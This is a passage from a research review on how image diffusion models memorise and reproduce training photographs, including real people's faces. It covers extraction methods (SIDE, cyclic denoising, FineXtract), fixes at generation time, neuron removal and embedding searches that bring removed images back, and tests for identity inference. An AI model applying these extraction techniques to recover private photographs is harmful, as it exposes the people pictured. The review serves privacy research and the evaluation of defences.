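| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

Webster writes that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, but lists four in the results table. With either figure, exact copies fell much more than template copies. Controlled training experiments are needed to determine why removing duplicates helps and what part the text encoder plays.

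The counts can't be used as rates to compare the models. Webster tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney with prompts that had scored highly on Stable Diffusion 1, and entered only about 100 of them into Midjourney, by hand. A picture that only Midjourney had memorised would not appear in the table.

Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion 1 that other developers fine-tuned to make more photographic pictures, produced more exact copies than the original. A fine-tuned model can therefore reproduce photographs that the original memorised, as well as any it memorises from the fine-tuning images.

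### Real people in answer to product prompts

Yarkoni and colleagues found that template copies can also include people. They reasoned that shops selling printed goods photograph a human model once in a plain shirt, then use software to paste thousands of designs onto the photo.

The researchers collected 108 short product phrases from such shops, without using the training set, and combined them with simple descriptions such as a colour. They identified 67 templates in about 11,400 outputs of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 43 of the 108 phrases produced at least one. Some outputs showed real shop models, and a request for a blue T-shirt was enough to reproduce a real person's face. The researchers traced these people to the original photographs and could identify one of them by name.

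The Lotz prompt included her name, but someone who asks only for a T-shirt has no reason to think the wearer is a real person and might use the picture in an advertisement. The wearer could be recognisable even if the face is distorted, because the model also copied tattoos, haircuts and poses. In one case it combined a tattoo from one photograph with hair from another, which makes it hard to say whose picture was copied.

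The researchers judged the copies by eye, then showed 70 volunteers 56 of the source images with outputs made from the same prompts. The volunteers generally agreed with the researchers' labels.

It's unclear how often this happens in normal use. The product phrases occur in 818 of 1.8 million prompts (about 0.05%) in a public collection from Stable Diffusion users, and in 0.18% of prompts in a larger Midjourney collection. Yarkoni and colleagues tried 35 short prompts from the two collections, and 15 of them (43%) produced a known template. They chose the prompts for their brevity, so this rate doesn't apply to product prompts in general.

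### Extraction without captions

Two white-box methods recover training images from Stable Diffusion without any caption, so a developer cannot prevent all copying by blocking certain words in prompts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIDE*, replaced captions with labels derived from the model's own output. They generated a large batch of pictures, grouped similar ones automatically, and discarded the loose groups. They then fine-tuned the model lightly to generate pictures from a chosen group on request. A tight group may surround a memorised image, so generating from that group makes a copy more likely. The fine-tuning used only generated pictures, so it could not have introduced the training images that the model reproduced.

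A test of the extraction method SIDE compared 512,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a list of training images already known to be memorised. With plain sampling and no caption, no output reached an SSCD similarity score of 0.4. With SIDE, 0.131% of outputs, or about 670 images, scored above 0.6, but they reproduced only about 30 different training images. Because the comparison covered only known cases, it would have missed copies of any other training images.

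SIDE's results on faces need more caution. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 25,000 celebrity portraits and highlight a success rate of 20.5%, against 8.7% for an older method. That rate counts outputs that scored between 0.4 and 0.5, which is below the usual cut-off. Only 0.03% of the outputs, about 15 of 50,000, scored above 0.6. SIDE increases copying in this model, but most of the 20.5% may be ordinary resemblance between portraits.

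*MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that steers the model towards outputs that a membership inference classifier scores as likely training data. The method recovered hundreds of images from pretrained models on standard benchmarks.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* adapts a method from physics in which researchers repeatedly shake or squeeze a disordered material until it settles into a stable arrangement. The method adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it, and feeds the result back in, up to 10,000 times. With too little noise, the picture decays into a flat colour or a simple pattern. With more noise, it keeps changing until it reaches an image that the model restores repeatedly, sometimes for thousands of cycles. An image this stable may have been memorised from the training data.

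The method recovered furnished rooms, bags, brand logos and the placeholder graphics that websites show when a photograph is missing when it was run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an empty prompt. The researchers confirmed these by finding close matches on the web. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* had already traced two of the rooms to duplicated LAION images.

None of the identified images from the empty prompt was a photograph of a person, whereas most of the copies that Carlini and colleagues found showed people. Captions that name people probably account for much of the difference, since they lead the model to produce pictures it would seldom produce without them. But once produced, such pictures can be just as stable as those from the empty prompt. The researchers used Lotz's name to generate her portrait, then removed the name and continued. In four of five runs,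 the portrait persisted through all 1,000 further cycles.

The same check missed another known copy, a news photograph of the footballer Freddy Adu, which disappeared in all five runs. Long survival is good evidence of memorisation, but a picture that fades may be memorised too. The method also requires control over the denoising process, which ordinary image services don't offer. Nobody has measured what share of a model's memorised images it finds.

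### Newer models

Most of these results concern Stable Diffusion 1, a model from 2022. Its successor, Stable Diffusion 2, appears to produce far fewer exact copies. Kim and No observed almost none in version 2.1. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes exact copying as much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data, and tests version 2.0 only for template copies. Many of the listed examples in that test had low SSCD scores, which suggests that the lists overstate how much version 2.0 copies.

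*MMDT* (2025), a broad safety benchmark for models that work with images and text, reaches the opposite conclusion and finds that Stable Diffusion 2 memorises more than any other model it covers. The disagreement may come from the benchmark's measures, which are pixel distance and CLIP similarity. CLIP gives a high score to two pictures of the same subject even if neither copies the other, and the benchmark's results show much stronger memorisation of concepts than of pixels. A model that draws the requested subject more faithfully could therefore score worse without copying more photographs. Studies that use SSCD or direct matching are more informative about near copies.

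There is little evidence on later models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that few verified pairs of prompts and copied images exist for SDXL, the larger model that followed. The researchers therefore fine-tuned SDXL on 51 of Webster's image-caption pairs until it copied them. This is a reasonable way to test a defence, but it can't show whether the released model copies any of its training images.

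Kim and No wrote in 2026 that researchers had not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, a model family from Black Forest Labs. In a partial exception, Yarkoni and colleagues took product phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried them on three models from 2024: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. All three still produced some recognisable templates, though less than older models did. In one output from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the template had broken down but a person in the same distinctive pose remained.

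These examples show that some copying persists, but without rates they don't show how common it is. Reusing old phrases also favours the newer models, because it can reveal only the copying they share with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A fair test would run a new search on each model.

Closed services are also harder to study because they refuse some prompts. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses 10 images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised, many of them showing recognisable celebrities. The researchers wanted to make comparison pictures with DALL-E, but it refused many of the prompts. *MMDT* also records refusals from DALL-E models when prompts contained celebrities' names. Such refusals protect people from ordinary users of the service, but they also prevent outsiders from telling whether the underlying model has memorised a photograph.

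Video generators need separate tests because a clip could copy a single frame, a movement or both. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (Rahman, Perera and Patel, 2024) examines copying by video diffusion models.

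## Controlled training experiments and theory: why some images are copied

Most of the photographs that researchers have extracted from Stable Diffusion had many duplicates in its training set. Showing that duplication caused the copying would require retraining the model without the duplicates and changing nothing else, which is very expensive for a model of that size. Researchers have instead worked out what a perfectly trained model would do, trained small models repeatedly, and altered the text input of models that were already trained.

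### What a perfect fit would produce

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, base their analysis on an ideal denoiser, which always guesses the probability-weighted average of the candidate pictures. If the training set consists of $n$ photographs $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the ideal guess for a noisy picture $x_t$ is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,y_i\rVert^2 / 2(1-a_t)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,y_j\rVert^2 / 2(1-a_t)\right)}$$

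A photograph gets a large weight if its dimmed version $\sqrt{a_t}\,y_i$ lies close to the noisy picture. Because the formula divides by the noise level $1-a_t$, the weights become more unequal as the noise falls.

Take a training set of two pictures with one pixel each, one white (+1) and one black (−1), and suppose the noisy pixel has the value 0.5:

| $a_t$ | Weight of white | Weight of black | Ideal guess |
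| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (nearly all noise) | 53% | 47% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 0.61 |
| 0.9 (little noise) | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1.00 |

Under heavy noise the guess is a mid-grey that appears in neither picture. Under light noise it is the white picture.

Real photographs have thousands of pixels, so the weights sharpen much earlier. For example, two pictures of 32 by 32 colour pixels might typically differ by 0.5 at each value, on the same scale from −1 to 1. At step 500 of the original 1,000-step schedule, a noisy version of the first looks like static, but the ideal denoiser would typically give the first picture around a hundred trillion times as much weight as the second. With fine enough steps, it would end on a training photograph every time.

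So a diffusion model can make new pictures only because its network falls short of the ideal. It falls short partly because it is too small to store every photograph and compare each one with the noise. Stable Diffusion has fewer than six weights for each training image, while even a compressed image consists of 16,384 numbers. The network reduces its error mostly by learning what many pictures have in common, such as how light falls on a face, and guesses based on these common features need not match any one photograph.

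A network can still come close to the ideal for a few photographs, and the formula suggests which ones. A picture that occurs 300 times in the training set gets 300 times the weight of a single copy and is counted 300 times in the training error. When the network is given a caption, the average covers only the photographs with that caption. If there is only one, the ideal guess is that photograph, even when the input is pure noise.

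### Small models that researchers can retrain

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 tiny photographs, so training on it takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the dataset, and generated 65,536 images from each, about a million in all. Using the relative distance, they found near copies of 1,280 different training photographs, or 2.5% of the dataset. Because they searched the training set directly, this experiment measures what the models produce, not what an outsider could recover.

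These models had no captions, and the researchers generated pictures at random, so copying requires neither captions nor a deliberate search for likely cases. But each model had only 25,000 training images, so the 2.5% can't be applied to a model trained on hundreds of millions.

Training on random halves of the dataset also allows a direct comparison between models trained on a photograph and models that were not. Carlini and colleagues hid the left half of 100 photographs, had the models fill in each one 5,000 times, and selected the ten completions that scored highest on a membership test. These were substantially closer to the original if the photograph had been in the training set. The visible half was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from training.

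The researchers also compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the previous decade. In a GAN, one network generates pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The generator never receives a training photograph, only feedback from the second network. Carlini and colleagues took finished models that other developers had trained on all of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million images from each. FID is a standard measure of image quality, and lower is better:

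| Model | Type | Photographs copied | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

The best diffusion model copied twice as many photographs as the GAN of equal quality. Carlini and colleagues also conclude that better generators tend to memorise more. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because DiffBigGAN makes much better pictures than E2GAN but copied fewer photographs.

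Some photographs seem easy to memorise whatever the model. Carlini and colleagues trained a GAN on half the dataset, and it copied 361 photographs, 244 of which were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models copied. The overlap expected by chance is about ten. They left the reason to future research.

### Duplicates, dataset size and captions

To test the effect of duplication, Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 near duplicates from CIFAR-10, trained again and generated the same number of images as before. The number of copied photographs fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The comparison may be unfair, because the 1,280 came from 16 models, each trained on half the data, while the paper describes the 986 as the output of a single model. Sixteen models together should copy a wider range of photographs than one, which could account for part of the drop.

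Removing duplicates did not stop the copying, since the model still reproduced 986 photographs. Carlini and colleagues expected removing duplicates to help much more in models like Stable Diffusion, where they had seen a stronger link between duplication and extraction.

They also added pictures of random noise to the training set, some once and others repeatedly, and measured how much the model had learned about each. For some of these pictures, two copies were enough to reach the maximum score. The test relied on the training error, so it doesn't show that the model would generate the pictures. The score also didn't always rise with more copies, which the researchers thought might be because some noise pictures are harder to learn than others.

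Other training experiments varied the size of the dataset, the captions and the capacity of the model. According to Kim and No, Gu and colleagues identified small datasets and uninformative labels as critical factors in memorisation. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds a result on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Models memorised more strongly when these matrices were larger. This fits the argument about model capacity, because larger matrices have more room for individual pictures.

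According to Kim and No, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* found that specific captions are a major driver of copying. This is compatible with the finding about uninformative labels, because a label can be useless as a description and still single out one picture, as a serial number does. The label's effect in the formula for the ideal denoiser depends on how many photographs share it. The same research proposed training with several captions for each image, or with random changes to the caption, so that no fixed phrase belongs to one picture. A personal name is about as specific as a caption can be, and many people have only a few photographs online under their name.

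Training photographs that merely look alike can also affect what a model generates. In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of 120 pictures of a landmark, varying how similar the pictures were, and then prompted it for the landmark together with another object. The more uniform the training pictures, the more often the landmark crowded out the other object. The experiment didn't count copies, and it covered three landmarks and no people. If the effect carries over to people, a model may generate a rigid likeness of someone whose online pictures all resemble one portrait, close to that portrait even without exact duplicates.

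### How guidance reinforces a copy

The guidance that developers use to strengthen prompts can also strengthen a memorised picture. Kim and colleagues analyse this step by step, with guidance strength $g$ (the $1+w$ of the earlier formula). At the first step, where the input is pure noise, the guess without a prompt is close to the average of the whole training set, $\mu$. If the model has memorised the photograph $x^*$ that belongs to the prompt, the guess with the prompt is already close to $x^*$. Guidance combines the two into

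$$\hat{x} \approx \mu + g\,(x^* - \mu)$$

At the common setting of 7.5, guidance multiplies every difference between the memorised photograph and the average by 7.5. If a value is 0.5 on average and 0.6 in the photograph, the guided guess is 1.25. This exaggerated guess determines the next step's input, which goes to both branches, so the branch without a prompt also starts to receive traces of the photograph. Once both branches guess $x^*$, the exaggeration cancels, because $g\,x^* + (1-g)\,x^* = x^*$, and the result is a faithful copy.

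The researchers checked this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating 20 outputs for each of 446 of Webster's image-caption pairs. For 135 prompts, at least one output scored above 0.7 on SSCD. With these prompts, the captioned guess was closer to the training photograph from the first step, and its median error then fell sharply. With the other prompts, the error grew.

The measurements fit the theory, but guidance stayed at 7.5 throughout, so they can't show how much copying a lower setting would prevent. The mathematics also assumes ideal predictions, which real networks make for only some of their training images. It does explain how an image that the network has already learned too well can dominate the whole generation process.

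### The role of padding

Kim and No found another cause in how Stable Diffusion's first version processes prompts. It converts each prompt into exactly 77 tokens: a start marker, the prompt's words or pieces of words, an end-of-text marker, and padding to fill the remaining places. CLIP's text encoder then produces a separate embedding for each token.

CLIP's training directly optimises only the embedding of the end marker, which summarises the whole caption. The software pads short prompts by repeating this marker, so for a 20-token prompt the image network receives more than 50 nearly identical copies of the summary.

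To see which parts matter, Kim and No took 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image and replaced some of the embeddings with zeros or with other embeddings. They compared each result with the picture the model had made from the unaltered prompt:

| Change to the text input | SSCD similarity to the unaltered output |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the end marker only | 0.95 |
| Replace the padding with exact copies of the end marker | 0.85 |
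| Remove the prompt's words | 0.42 |
| Remove the padding only | 0.07 |
| Remove the end marker and the padding, keep the words | 0.04 |

The picture barely changes without the end marker, because the padding holds dozens of near copies of that marker. Without the padding, the picture is different, even though all the words and one full summary of the prompt remain. In another test, Kim and No swapped embeddings between two prompts. Swapping only the end marker had no effect, while swapping both the marker and the padding produced the other prompt's picture.

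Removing all the padding can also damage the image, so a low score partly reflects a worse picture. Padding can't by itself explain why a model copies one photograph and not another, since many equally short prompts cause no copying. It seems to amplify memorisation that has another cause, such as duplicate images or a unique caption.

Kim and No go further and argue that padding is the main reason Stable Diffusion 2.1 produces almost no exact copies. That version uses a different text encoder, which pads with an exclamation mark. But its developers had also removed duplicates from the training data, and most researchers attribute the lack of copies to that. Comparing the two versions can't show which change was responsible because both were made at once.

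Kim and No showed that changing the padding in the old model reduces copying, even though its training data stays the same. This shows that the finished network relies on the repeated summary. A network trained with neutral padding from the start might have learned to rely on something else. Training the same model on duplicated data with each kind of padding would settle the question.

### Fixes at the moment of generation

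Kim and No's own fix works during generation and needs no retraining. It replaces the padding with exclamation marks and blanks the end marker. On the 458 prompts, similarity to the original output fell to 0.08, and different starting noise again gave different pictures. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the match between picture and prompt hardly changed. The fix was weaker on Webster's full set of 500 prompts, which includes many partial copies, and average similarity there was still 0.39.

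Other methods add random words to the prompt, adjust its embedding, change how much attention the network pays to each token, or search for starting noise that doesn't lead to the memorised picture. *You Don't Need All That Attention* compares several of these with a new method that combines attraction and repulsion. The method looks for tokens that receive unusually high attention and reduces it, which gives a modified guess $f^{+}$. It then steers towards this guess and away from the ordinary one:

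$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = f(x_t,t) + s\,\big[f^{+}(x_t,t,c) - f(x_t,t)\big] - r\,\big[f(x_t,t,c) - f(x_t,t)\big]$$

Here $s$ sets the strength of the attraction and $r$ that of the repulsion. The comparison uses only prompts whose outputs originally scored above 0.7, and each method runs at the setting that gives the lowest similarity to the training image within a limit on lost prompt match. The numbers are average SSCD scores:

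| Method | Version 1.4, exact copies | Version 1.4, partial copies | Version 2.0, partial copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fix | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random extra tokens | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Adjusted prompt embedding | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Rescaled attention | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Attraction and repulsion | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Most of the methods deal well with exact copies. For partial copies in version 1.4, even the best method leaves the average near the usual 0.5 cut-off. The paper's attention measurements suggest a reason. The end marker receives far more attention for exact copies than for ordinary prompts, but for partial copies it receives no more than usual, and even less early in the process, so a fix aimed at the end marker has no excess attention to correct.

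The results also depend heavily on the settings and the test. The method that adjusts the prompt embedding leaves a similarity of 0.12 in this comparison but 0.51 in Kim and No's. Kim and No ran it at a fixed recommended setting on different prompts, and measured similarity to the original output instead of the training photograph. A developer who reports using such a fix should therefore also report the settings and the test.

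If the prompt is suppressed, the picture may no longer show what the user asked for. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead strengthens the influence of the prompt's words. The method spreads attention over neighbouring tokens during the first few steps. Throughout the process, it also doubles the weight of the prompt's words and cuts the weight of the padding to a tenth. On Webster's 500 prompts, one setting gave an average similarity of 0.23 to the training images. The starting-noise method can reach the same figure, but its pictures matched the prompts less well. This is what one would expect if the padding, rather than the words, carries most of the memorised signal.

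### Does the memory remain?

None of these fixes changes the model's weights. *You Don't Need All That Attention* acknowledges that the memorised information may remain in the model and aims only to keep it out of generated images. This can protect people if a company runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the model can leave the fix out.

A more permanent approach is to find and disable the part of the network that holds a memorised picture. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the layers through which text enters Stable Diffusion 1.4 for neurons that responded far more strongly to a memorised prompt than to ordinary ones. They switched these neurons off until different starting noise no longer led to the same picture, then switched them back on in turn to find out which ones mattered. Many training images depended on just a few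 neurons, or even one.

Jeong and Lee found something similar with attention heads, which are larger units, each with its own attention pattern. For 388 of 500 memorised prompts, switching off a single head stopped the copying, though not necessarily the same head each time. They tried every head in all 16 layers and counted a prompt if any one of them worked, so each prompt had many chances to be counted.

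Both experiments tested only the original prompt. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, asked whether another input could still bring the picture back. The team includes both lead authors of *Finding NeMo*. After disabling the supposed memory, they searched for a text embedding that would make the model produce the known photograph. The search starts from the original prompt's embedding and changes it in 50 small steps, each of which lowers the training error on that photograph. They tested the *Finding NeMo* method and a second one, Wanda, which removes individual weights. A picture counted as recovered if at least one of ten outputs scored above 0.7:

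| Model and input | Average SSCD | Pictures reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered model, original prompt | 0.90 | 98% |
| Neurons disabled, original prompt | 0.33 | 20% |
| Neurons disabled, searched embedding | 0.91 | 99% |
| Weights removed (Wanda), original prompt | 0.20 | 0% |
| Weights removed (Wanda), searched embedding | 0.76 | 72% |
| Unaltered model, non-memorised picture, searched embedding | 0.48 | 0% |

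Recovery within 50 steps is good evidence that the model retained something, but recovery after a long search would prove little, because the search itself could put the picture into the embedding. The search uses the photograph, and a full text embedding in this model has 59,136 numbers, more than the compressed picture. The last row of the table largely rules out this explanation for 50-step searches. They did not reproduce pictures that the model hadn't memorised, although they raised the average similarity for those pictures from 0.17 to 0.48. Reproducing an arbitrary picture reliably took more than 500 steps.

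The method needs the photograph as input, so it can't extract an unknown one. It can show whether a model can still easily be made to reproduce a picture that someone claims to have removed.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local. The embeddings that trigger one picture are widely scattered and activate the network in different ways, and the two removal methods pick out inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. This is compatible with much of what the earlier experiments found. Hintersdorf and colleagues had noted that their neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. A few neurons can therefore control whether one prompt produces a picture without storing the picture. The evidence now favours this reading over the stronger claim that those neurons store the memory.

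As an alternative, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tune the whole model while repeatedly searching for embeddings that still produce the picture, and report more robust removal. The aim is narrower than concept erasure, since the model should lose one photograph but still be able to draw its subject. Tests designed for concept erasure can therefore mislead. In their experiments, UnlearnDiffAtk, an established method for bringing back erased concepts, failed to recover the memorised pictures from the models with disabled neurons or removed weights, even though those models still contained them.

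## Recognisable people without a copied photograph

A model treated with Kowalczuk and colleagues' removal method can pass a copy test and still generate images of the person in the deleted photograph. That person may object more to a new picture showing them somewhere they have never been than to a copy of a portrait that was already public.

Some researchers have therefore tested people instead of images, mostly by checking whether a model's training data included any pictures of a given person.

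### Testing for a person

Identity inference, as Vora and colleagues define it, doesn't require the photograph that the developers used. In principle, someone who suspects that a company scraped their old profile could run the test with pictures taken last week.

The researchers trained small diffusion models that take no text input on two datasets of faces. LFW has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. With white-box access to a model, they took several photographs of one person, covered random parts of each face, added noise and had the model restore the pictures. They expected a model that had trained on the person to restore the pictures more accurately and consistently.

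For photograph $k$, let $E_t^{(k)}$ be the distance between the original and the restoration at step $t$. The researchers took the mean and standard deviation of these errors over all the steps, averaged each over the photographs to get $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and computed

$$S = e^{-(\mu+\sigma)}$$

They inferred that a person was in the training data if $S$ was at least 0.5. With eight photographs of each person, the test gave these AUC values. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the training set scores higher than one from outside it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

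| Type of model | LFW | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original design of Ho and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Variant with faster sampling (DDIM) | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Latent diffusion, as in Stable Diffusion | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Using more photographs raised the AUC, which reached about 0.85 with five photographs for the latent model on LFW. The AUC was lower for all three models on CelebA, which is about 15 times larger than LFW, so the signal may be weaker still in a model trained on billions of images.

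It's also unclear what the experiment measured, because the paper describes the split between training and test data in two incompatible ways. In one passage the datasets are split by photograph, so the same person can appear in both sets, while in another they are split by person. If the split was by person, the model had already trained on every dataset photograph of the people in its training set. Unless the test pictures of those people came from elsewhere, the results don't show that the model can reveal a person from new pictures.

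The published threshold is puzzling too. A score of 0.5 requires $\mu+\sigma$ to be about 0.69, but the error is totalled over the whole picture. A 128-by-128 colour picture has 49,152 values, so the model would have to restore each one to within about 0.003, which is finer than the brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The researchers presumably rescaled the errors without saying so.

When the test is used to accuse a developer, its false positive rate matters most, but the paper doesn't report how often the test detects people correctly when that rate is low. The best accuracy was 92%. If the error rate were the same for people whose pictures the developer had and people whose pictures it never had, the test would wrongly flag 8% of the second group.

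Vora and colleagues also tried to generate training images of the people they had identified, and reported success rates of up to 91.6%. They counted an attempt as successful if at least one of ten candidate images was visually correlated with a training image. But the method starts from a photograph of the person with features such as the eyes or mouth left visible, so some resemblance was inevitable.

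### Models that put names to faces

In a later study, *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, Webster and Furon examine whether models like CLIP, which match pictures with captions, have learned to connect a person's face with their name. The study has much better error rates, but it doesn't test image generators.

The test gives the model photographs of a person with captions that contain either the right name or one of many wrong ones. A face carries little information about a name, so a model that wasn't trained on the two together should choose roughly at random. If it keeps choosing the right name across differently worded captions, it was probably trained on photographs of that person. The wrong names should come from a similar cultural background, because otherwise the model could choose correctly from appearance alone.

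Webster and Furon used about 8,000 people from a public face dataset. They counted roughly 7,000 as members because their names occurred more than ten times in the captions of LAION's English-language data, and about 1,000 as non-members. On four models trained on that data, their version of the test identified 25–36% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.25%, and 53–61% at 1%. The result at 0.25% is a rough estimate, since that rate amounts to only two or three of the 1,000 non-members.

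Webster and Furon then withheld the names and had the method pick each person's name from a list of about a million. It identified roughly a third of the people with very few errors. Models trained on DataComp were still vulnerable, even though the dataset's developers had blurred faces to protect privacy. Webster and Furon conclude that the blurring was probably too weak.

This shows that developers need to test a privacy measure on the finished model, though not that a generator can draw these people. It also makes likenesses harder to interpret, because the first version of Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. That encoder may already associate a name with a certain appearance because of pictures in CLIP's training data, even if the generator's developers never had those pictures.

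### Models fine-tuned on one person

People are most exposed when someone fine-tunes a model on a few photographs of them. A typical set has about five pictures, often with the same caption. The ideal denoiser's best guess for that caption is then an average of only those five photographs. The model also trains on each photograph many times. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, the standard recipe used 200 training steps per picture.

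An outsider also has an advantage that doesn't exist with an ordinary model. People who share a fine-tuned model usually name the original it came from, so anyone can download both and compare them. The paper's method, FineXtract, relies on this comparison. It assumes that the pictures the fine-tuned model tends to make, with distribution $p'$, lie between those of the original model, $p$, and the fine-tuning photographs, $q$:

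$$p'(x) \propto p(x)^{1-\lambda}\, q(x)^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the amount of fine-tuning. Taking logarithms and solving for $q$ gives a rule for combining the noise guesses of the original network $f$ and the fine-tuned network $f'$:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = f'(x_t,t) + (w-1)\left[f'(x_t,t) - f(x_t,t)\right], \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The rule exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning moved a value in the guess from 0.2 to 0.3 and $w$ is 3, that value is 0.5 in the combined guess. When the caption is known, FineXtract also exaggerates the caption's effect. It generates 50 pictures for each training image, groups similar ones, and keeps the most central picture of each group.

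The researchers tested FineXtract on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with sets of ten artworks by one artist and sets of four to six photographs of one object. They also tested ten fine-tuned models shared on Hugging Face, a site for distributing models. The table gives the share of fine-tuning images that FineXtract recovered at two SSCD cut-offs. DreamBooth, unlike LoRA, retrains most of the network.

| Fine-tuning images | Method | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 |
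| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artworks | DreamBooth | 22% | 6% |
| Artworks | LoRA | 5% | 1% |
| Objects | DreamBooth | 45% | 25% |
| Objects | LoRA | 18% | 4% |
| Shared models | DreamBooth | 38% | 13% |
| Shared models | LoRA | 11% | 2% |

According to the paper's summary, FineXtract recovers about 20% of the images in most cases. That figure uses the 0.6 cut-off, which the researchers call loose. At their strict cut-off of 0.7, the share ranges from 1% to 25%.

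Some of these matches may not be copies. A model fine-tuned on five photographs of one toy should draw that toy accurately, and a new picture of it could score fairly high for similarity to a training photograph. Comparing the training photographs with one another would show how much of the similarity comes from the subject.

Much of the leakage doesn't depend on FineXtract. For objects and DreamBooth, ordinary guidance with the same grouping step recovered 36% of the images at the loose cut-off and 15% at the strict one. The caption matters more than the method. In a smaller test on four artists, FineXtract recovered 35% of the images at the loose cut-off with the full caption and none with an empty one. The researchers also compared the two models' weights to partly reconstruct the captions, often including the artist's name, and recovered 15% of the images with those.

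Larger and more varied training sets made extraction harder. Altering the pictures before fine-tuning also helped. Cutting a square out of each picture reduced the extraction rate in the four-artist test from 35% to 8%, and stronger random changes reduced it to 3%. But the fine-tuned models then reproduced the alterations, which made most of the pictures they generated unusable.

On SDXL, the rate in the four-artist test was 25%. The paper also reports a test on FLUX, but the six numbers in the results table for that test are identical to image-quality scores in another table, so they were probably copied there by mistake.

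The main experiments didn't use photographs of real people, so the rate for faces is unknown. Even a low rate could do harm if the fine-tuning pictures were private.

### What a likeness proves about training

Suppose a generator produces a picture that is clearly of a particular person. Whether this is evidence that the developer trained on their photographs depends on how likely the picture would be otherwise. Write $T$ for "the developer trained on pictures of this person" and $R$ for "the output is recognisable". By Bayes' rule,

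$$\frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(\text{not } T \mid R)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(R \mid \text{not } T)}$$

If the user supplied a photograph, the last fraction is close to 1, because an editing model will probably keep the face whether or not it was in the training data.

The calculation is different when the prompt is a name with no photograph. If a model trained on the person drew a recognisable face from their name 30% of the time, and a model without such training did so by chance 0.1% of the time, the ratio of the two rates would be 300. An investigator who began with odds of 1 to 10 (about 9%) that the person was in the training data should, after seeing such a face, end with odds of 30 to 1 (about 97%).

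A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one. With the same numbers, it would lower the probability only from about 9% to 6.5%. If the person's pictures circulated without their name, prompting with the name may not produce a likeness even if the developer trained on every picture.

The rate of chance resemblance also needs measuring, because a name can suggest sex, age and ethnicity. Using Webster and Furon's approach, an investigator could generate pictures from many comparable names and check whether those from the person's own name look unusually like that person. Even a strong result would establish only that some developer's training data linked the name to the face. That link might have come from the text encoder or from later fine-tuning.

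### The suits against xAI and Stability AI

Several lawsuits filed in 2026 depend on where a likeness came from. Most concern Grok, a chatbot that can alter photographs and is built into the social network X. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, became SpaceXAI in July. All the claims below are allegations.

The first suit dates from 23 January and concerns sexualised pictures, mainly of adults. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of failing to provide safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Two plaintiffs said they had posted ordinary photographs on X and found altered versions within days, KQED reported. These claims don't depend on what xAI used for training, since the photographs were already on the platform.

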